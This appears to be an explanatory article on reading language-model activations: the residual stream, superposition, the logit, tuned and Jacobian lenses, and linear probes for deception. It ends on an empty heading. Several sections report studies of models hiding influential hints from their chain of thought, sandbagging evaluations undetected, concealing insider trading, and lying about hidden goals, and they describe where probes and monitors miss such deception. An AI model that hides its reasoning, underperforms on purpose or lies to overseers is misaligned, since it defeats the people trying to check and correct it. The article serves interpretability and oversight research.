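# Reading a language model's reasoning from its residual stream

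## What is the residual stream, and why try to read it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a set of vectors (long lists of numbers) that represent the text so far. The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps at each point in the text. Everything the model has computed about its input or is about to write must pass through these vectors, so researchers have built several kinds of tools for translating them into a form people can read.

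### How a transformer processes text

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each one. In every layer, an attention step then moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. In these models, attention lets a position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. After the attention step, a small feed-forward network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately.

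Both steps add their result to the vector that is already there. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write the update as

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the vector that arrives at layer ℓ and f stands for everything the layer computes. At any depth, then, the residual stream is a running sum of the starting vector and every layer's contribution up to that point. Information stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly this, apparently to free up room.

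After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed grid of numbers called the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a prompt of a hundred tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Going through them one at a time would not help, because no single coordinate has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers' weights to match would give a model that behaves exactly as before.

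A short prompt shows what the layers do with this space. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model wrote only that sentence. When it had just written "ook", the middle of "crookedly", the vector at that position held little more than the identity of the token at the bottom of the stack. Attention then added material from earlier positions, including the sentence to copy and the instruction about the sum. The researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens to translate the activation at each layer into a ranked list of words. At the earlier readable layers, the list included "arithmetic" and "math". The intermediate value, "nine", appeared at higher layers,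 and the answer, "seven", appeared higher still. In the last few layers, the next piece of text, "edly", replaced the arithmetic.

### Concepts as directions

Most attempts to read an activation assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In the classic example, from older word vectors, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of directions for concepts such as "this is a question" and "this is about dogs". Each weight gives the strength of that concept, or feature, in the text at that point.

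A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a model that writes about everything from tax law to football needs many more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. This causes interference, because a feature that is strongly present makes its neighbours look slightly present too. Superposition is still useful as long as few features are active at once.

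Later work suggests that full-sized models also use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in four families of open language models. These models have to fit more than fifty thousand tokens, plus any more abstract concepts, into a few thousand dimensions at most.

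Superposition has a consequence for anyone trying to read the result. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two ideas that earlier writers had often run together: a model may store a feature as a direction, and an observer may be able to recover it with a linear readout, that is, by multiplying the activation by fixed weights and adding up. Suppose there are m features in all and at most k are active at once. A readout of feature i returns

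z₁⟨bᵢ, a₁⟩ + z₂⟨bᵢ, a₂⟩ + … + zₘ⟨bᵢ, aₘ⟩

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j, aⱼ is the direction that stores it, bᵢ is the direction the observer uses to look for feature i, and the brackets measure how far two directions overlap. Every term except the i-th is interference. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough to keep the interference small, and that one cannot do much better. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition idea. But an unrestricted decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Doubling the number of concepts active at once roughly doubles the space that an unrestricted decoder requires and roughly quadruples it for a linear one. So a simple linear tool can miss a feature that the activation does in fact contain.

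### Why the written reasoning is not enough

Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. Reading it is far easier than decoding vectors, and it is worth doing. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the incident had it been running. But the written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

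The best-known evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which reports experiments with planted hints. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently mattered, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that disclosed it. When training had rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they disclosed them less than 2% of the time.

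Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this option before, and an answer key obtained without permission. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. The rates also depend on the judge, so they shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of a model. On the same 10,276 cases, one automated method found 69.7% disclosure overall and another found 82.6%. Even with different wording and judges, no model disclosed the hint every time, and the kind of hint made a large difference. Models mentioned the answer key in 79.4% of the cases where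 it swayed them, but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

Some disclosures missing from a model's answer appear in its chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed the hint, such words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither. The true share of cases with no disclosure may be lower, because a keyword search misses paraphrases. In the cases that remain, the hint's influence is unverbalized, meaning that it is present inside the model but absent from everything the model wrote, so there is no text to monitor for it.

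*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on ordinary benchmark questions, without the planted hints that some might consider artificial. It looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that require opposite answers, with a different justification each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still sometimes failed.

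The newest models make the problem more pressing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning in innocent-looking text, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. Even so, the company concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible.

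### Four families of reading method

The alternative is to read the activations directly. Vocabulary lenses map an activation to a ranked list of tokens, as in the arithmetic example above. Probes are small classifiers trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a statement is true. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. Verbalizers are language models that take an activation as input and write text about it; the system in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether the text is enough to rebuild the activation.

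### Decodable, used, explanatory

When one of these methods indicates that an activation contains some fact, a researcher might want to conclude that the fact can be decoded from the activation, that the model uses it, or that it explains what the model did. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

Decoding is the easiest to establish. If a probe predicts a property accurately on new examples, the activation carries information about that property. But an earlier step may have produced that information without any later step using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this leftover information.

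Finding out whether the model uses a fact requires intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. The two standard methods are steering and patching. Steering adds a vector to the activation h, giving h + αv, where v is the direction for a concept and α sets the strength. Patching replaces all or part of the activation with another value, such as one recorded on a different prompt or an average over many prompts. In one patching experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Without intervention, it answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer component of its activations for a rugby component and left the rest unchanged, it answered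 "Rugby".

A probe can decode information that a model does not use, and it can miss information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates both cases in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the same kind of position flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related mismatch in a language model's true-or-false judgements. Many of the features that a probe relied on had little effect on the output when removed, and the ones that did matter were mainly those to which the model's own answer was also sensitive.

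In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a version of DeepSeek look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They then fed the model's written reasoning back into it and trained probes to detect whether that reasoning contained particular steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have been detecting what the model had just read.

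Li and colleagues then patched the activations, replacing the component along the vulnerability direction with its average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Patching random directions as a control changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, because almost any disturbance to an activation has some effect. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051). The effect was slightly clearer on a related measure, where the intervention removed the vulnerability finding from 13 of the 27 answers that had contained it (p = 0.034). These results are moderate evidence that the model uses the direction.

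It does not explain the verdicts, 44 of which stayed the same with the direction averaged out. To explain a behaviour, a fact inside the model has to account for why the model did this and not something else, and changing the fact should change the behaviour predictably. Researchers can fail to find such an explanation even when they know the outside cause. In a second study, Li and colleagues added an authority's opinion to factual questions, and some of the answers changed. They searched the activations for a compact mechanism behind the change, using seven analyses, and isolated none, though they note that one may still exist.

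## What appears when an activation is translated straight into vocabulary words?

A model applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer, but a researcher can also apply it to an activation from an earlier layer. Vocabulary lenses do this, and they differ in how they first transform the activation.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020, leaves the activation as it is. It computes

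softmax(W_U norm(h))

where h is the activation, norm is the rescaling step that the model applies just before its final scores, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the model's next-token prediction if all the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue it well, the model must connect webs to spiders and spiders to legs. For many layers the logit lens gives only vague continuations, such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

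The logit lens works near the end of the model because the residual stream is a running sum and little remains to be added. In earlier layers it often produces gibberish, because a layer may store a word along a different direction from the one the last layer uses to write it. Layer 10, for example, may store "spider" this way.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a translation step for each layer:

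softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Here A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Belrose and colleagues trained both so that the lens's prediction at each layer would match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects for the change of coordinates, but it also trains the lens to predict the result of the remaining layers' computation.

### The Jacobian lens, step by step

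In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a small change to an activation. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position. Through attention, it also shifts the final residual stream at later positions. If δ is small enough, the shift at position t′ is close to

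(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up two things. In a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening "spider" in the activation makes the model likelier to write "eight". In most other sentences it just makes the model likelier to write "spider", now or a little later. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged:

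J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. It yields one matrix per layer, which then stays fixed for every prompt. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

With J_ℓ equal to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens again.

A model with two dimensions and two words shows what the correction does. The output direction is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and the activation is h = (0.2, 0.9). Ignoring normalization, the logit lens scores "cat" at 0.2 and "dog" at 0.9, which softmax turns into 33% and 67%. In this example, the later layers always swap the two axes. For this activation they add (0.7, −0.7), so the final vector is (0.9, 0.2) and "cat" scores higher. The Jacobian of a swap has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying h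 by it also gives (0.9, 0.2), so the Jacobian lens puts "cat" first with 67%. At this layer, the model stores "cat" along the axis that the output uses for "dog".

The same matrix also gives each token a direction, called its J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses these vectors to compare language models with vision models. It writes them as v = Jᵀu, where u is the token's direction at the output and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. In the toy model, v for "cat" is (0, 1). To a first approximation, and on average across contexts, adding v to an activation raises the token's score more than adding any other vector of the same length.

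On the spider prompt, "spiders" appears in the J-lens output at layer 21 of Gemma and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before it appears in the logit lens output. At layer 25, the J-lens list shifts to "legs" and "claws". Few of these words could come next in the sentence, but they name what the model needs to work out the next word.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100. On a prompt whose answer is the colour of Mars, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

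The tuned lens behaves this way because it is a form of regression, fitted to predict the output from the activation. If an activation contains signs that the answer will be a colour, the best prediction is a likely colour, even if the model has not yet determined which one. By contrast, the Jacobian measures how the output would change if one component of the activation grew slightly while everything else in the context stayed the same. Averaged over unrelated texts, increasing the "Mars" component slightly mostly makes the model more likely to write "Mars". In the earliest layers, the tuned lens hardly uses the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that its advantage over the logit lens there comes almost entirely from the bias b, which is the same for every input.

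The averaged Jacobian does have something in common with the tuned lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the averaged Jacobian would exactly equal the slope of a least-squares regression. The regression would predict the average of the model's present and future final-layer vectors from the current activation. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a model's output also depends on other positions in the text, so the two matrices differ in practice. Still, the result suggests that some of the tuned lens's trouble comes from targeting only the next token.

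Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes in a commentary published by Anthropic that versions of the J-lens that count only the effect on the current position score just slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain comes from including later positions, where the model may eventually write a word such as "basketball" even if it would make no sense as the next word.

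For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets include two-step factual questions, misspelled words and rhyming couplets. The J-lens ranked the hidden concept higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the factual questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and large on the other four. The tuned lens did worst, and on two sets it recovered almost none of the hidden concepts.

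The J-lens also did better in interventions. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the hidden concept disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one hidden concept for another changed the final answer more often with the J-lens. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they wanted a tool for seeing intermediate steps.

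### The J-space

A vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some weighted sum of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation, and the existence of such a sum is uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the sum to a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of points that these restricted sums can reach. Any activation then splits into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in that set, and a remainder.

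To measure the J-space's size, the researchers kept adding J-lens vectors to their reconstruction of an activation until adding another improved it less than adding another random direction did in a control. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 vectors. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the random directions explained. *J-Space* points out that this figure is a share of the variance, not of the dimensions or the information. Most of what varies from one activation to the next lies outside the J-space, including much of what the model tracks about syntax and individual tokens.

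The small component matters a great deal when the model has to report something. One experiment extends the "think of a sport" task, in which swapping one J-lens vector for another changed the model's answer from "Soccer" to "Rugby". This time the researchers derived a concept vector from the model's activations instead of the J-lens. They recorded the activation after the request "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the concept vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, which held about 93%.

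The researchers repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same strength, and counted how often the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers. Swapping pure J-lens vectors worked in 88% of trials, swapping the J-space part of the concept vector in 59%, and swapping the remainder in 5%. Even the remainder's effect seems to have gone through the J-space. It fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there.

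Some connection between J-lens vectors and the model's output was bound to appear, since the lens is defined by effects on output tokens. It is more surprising that the other 93% of the variance has so little effect. However, the experiment compares the two parts at equal strength, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes at its natural size. The J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, so scaling both parts to equal strength boosts it roughly fourfold relative to the remainder.

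### Early layers and false positives

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens fails to read what they hold. Yan and colleagues give a reason to suspect the lens, which replaces all the later layers with a single linear approximation. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the error of that approximation grew with distance from the output. They also found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the influence that the lens averages over. Using only the most influential 10–20% of positions made the lens noticeably better at finding intermediate concepts.

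*R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, provides more direct evidence by introducing a variant of the J-lens, also called the R-lens. When computing the Jacobian, the R-lens treats certain quantities as constants, such as the factor by which the model rescales its vectors, so that fewer errors build up working back from the output. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it finds "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't find it until layer 14. In most of the models, removing the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also made the answers worse than removing the J-lens ones did, which suggests that the model uses the early content. The R-lens readouts were no better in the smallest models, but in larger ones the J-lens itself causes at least some of the early noise.

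False positives are harder to identify. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" at the start of a list, its readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", related concepts that a reader could easily mistake for separate thoughts. Mentioning a concept in the prompt also put it in the readout on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. A word in the readout may therefore show only that the model has encountered the concept, not that it is reasoning with it.

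At some positions, the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce spurious ones. He recommends using it to form hypotheses about a model's behaviour but is less confident that it can confirm them.

### Concepts longer than one token

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that have a single-token name. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". The list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear because the model is counting a spider's legs or because it is processing text about eight spiders.

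Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For one, the template lens, they had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word itself. They averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages, then adjusted the average to bring out what distinguished that word from the rest. The resulting vectors found concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, whereas the J-lens got sharply worse as concepts got longer. But someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

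The oracle lens replaces the fixed vocabulary with phrases that one trained model proposes and another turns into vectors. On Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in activations, after a rescaling that evens out the dimensions. Given faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. It takes far more compute than the other lenses because it needs two extra trained models.

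In August 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presented a method that needs less compute and uses the J-lens only for a first clue. In one example, the researchers ask Llama 3.1 8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth. The researchers then give the model the prompt and tokens like this one, which it completes into candidate phrases. To score a candidate, they have the model read it in a fixed passage that ends with a neutral sentence about Paris. They compare the activations from that sentence, where traces of the concept remain, with the original activation.

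The researchers tested this Concept Lens on 2,400 prompts and five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It ranked the right concept in its top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore happened because the right phrase was not among the candidates. The proposing step also takes the prompt as input, so a plausible phrase can come from the text alone, and only the scoring step ties it to the activation.

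### Cost and replications

Fitting a J-lens requires one backward pass (a run through the network in reverse to compute derivatives) per residual stream dimension for each passage. With 4,096 dimensions and a thousand passages, that is about 4.1 million passes, though a computer can process many at once. After the matrices are computed, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication and the usual unembedding. Fewer passages can also be enough. In Gurnee and colleagues' own tests, a J-lens fitted on ten passages beat the other two lenses.

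Nanda and two junior researchers fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, another open model from Alibaba, using 25 passages, and reproduced some of the paper's findings. A coding agent working from the paper did much of the job well. They also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four passages. The fitting took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, and the lens seemed to do reasonably well on the tests, though they checked it only lightly.

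Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, which makes the single-token limit a little less restrictive. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or verse, the lens returned tokens meaning "what does it mean". Suppressing the directions for those tokens made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls this result preliminary.

Other people have since run the method on much smaller computers and models. *JLence* (2026) reproduces it on a single Apple computer with models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, applies it to a model with 0.8 billion parameters, where it beats the logit lens on all six of the original test sets. For a French prompt about the season after summer, the J-lens ranked "season" and "summer" first or second in the middle layers, while the logit lens ranked them around 1,000th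 or lower. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models. Its developers note that it is easy to overdo swaps on small models.

One independent attempt failed to show an advantage for the J-lens over the logit lens. It used GPT-2 small and medium, OpenAI models from 2019, and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would write next. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on more text did not change this result.

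The J-lens also did worst on Claude by this measure, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to find intermediate concepts, which the attempt did not test. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens did worse at predicting the following five tokens too, which is harder to dismiss because the lens is built from effects on later text. It may need a larger or more modern model than GPT-2.

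## What does a probe show about a model's state?

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. To detect lying, for example, the researcher collects activations from lies and from honest statements, then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A vocabulary lens instead returns a list of words that the researcher must interpret.

### How to train one

Most probes are linear. The standard kind uses logistic regression and computes

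p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the rest. The language model itself stays as it was.

A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. It uses the direction from one group's average activation to the other's:

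d = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation with the property and μ₀ is the average without it. The score of a new activation h is d · h, and a natural threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two averages.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and activations average (1, 0) for honest statements and (3, 2) for lies. The probe's direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 2). The midpoint is (2, 1), which scores 2×2 + 2×1 = 6, so the threshold is 6. A new activation of (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 2×1 = 8, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it as a lie.

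Logistic regression can give a different direction from the difference of means on the same data, because the difference of means doesn't account for the spread within each group. If the second number varied widely within each group and the first hardly varied, logistic regression would rely mostly on the first. This flexibility helps on data like the training set. But with fewer examples than dimensions, many directions separate the training examples perfectly, and most of them may fail on other data.

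Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lie detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers above lies. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the falsifications when the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns.

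### Has the probe just learned the task?

A flexible enough classifier can learn almost anything from labelled vectors, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this called selectivity. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then made a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a conjunction. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

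A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so we can learn little about ELMo from the network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

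Selectivity is also an imperfect measure of a probe, because low selectivity can come from the activations as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels leave nothing in the activations for a probe to use. Activations identify words, and the more clearly they do so, the more easily a probe can memorize each word's random label.

Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control,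 by an average of 0.28 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

A shuffled control rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test. A probe may still have learned a different property that happened to accompany the intended one. In the two-number example, suppose the first number tracks lying, the second tracks negative wording, and both were higher for the lies in the training data. An honest but negatively worded answer at (1, 3) then scores 8, the same as the lie at (3, 1).

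In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that a detector working on text rather than activations had learned which model was writing. It caught 89% of deliberate underperformance when the data mixed several models, but 2% when all the text came from the same model.

### A deception probe from 2025

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to detect deception (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training example has an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by a simple factual statement that the researchers insert as though the model had written it. The same statement is used with both instructions, and the probe reads the activations only at its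 opening words, such as "The blue whale is the", before the text shows whether the claim is true. Since only the instruction differs, the probe should detect an intention to deceive rather than falsehood.

The tests were much more elaborate than the training data, with the model concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations (sandbagging), or playing characters with a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on such test sets. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo team also tried difference-of-means probes and probes on sparse autoencoder features. Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text.

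The team aimed to set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and reported a detection rate of at least 96% at that threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens scored above it instead of 1% of whole responses. With the correction, detection on the role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%, which means that the original threshold flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

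Even if the true rate were 1%, it would apply only to ordinary requests. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this kind often flag fiction and harmless role-play as deceptive.

### New kinds of lies

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The resulting probe averaged 0.689, with 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to lie but only 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. Probes trained on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations on those datasets do separate lies from honest answers. But a direction that works on one dataset often fails on another, either because models represent different lies differently or because each dataset has its own incidental cues that distinguish lies from honest answers.

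Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Picking the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for a single probe chosen in advance.

Models trained to lie are a harder test for probes than models told to lie. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, made 13 such models. One kind believes that the user is female, reasons about this in its chain of thought, and denies knowing it when asked. For the Apollo recipe, median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on the model's answers to the follow-up question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

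Simple linear probes can also rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, tested five probes, and each made this error on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Whole language models trained to detect lies also had trouble with unfamiliar lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that such models had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types of lies but 0.70–0.75 on new ones.

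The best evidence that probes can do better comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, then tested them on agents that secretly pursue a side task. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still rising at the largest amount of training data.

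The researchers also tested the probe on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, and on one of their own. On five of the eight, the probe distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so a monitor that reads only the text can't tell which it is. The falsehoods in the probe's training data, by contrast, contradicted facts in the transcript or common knowledge.

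The probe with these results is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so its success doesn't show that a single direction for lying exists. The model's own leaning towards "yes" or "no" on the follow-up question did about as well without a probe (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe). Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms may be a problem in deployment.

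### Probes in deployed systems

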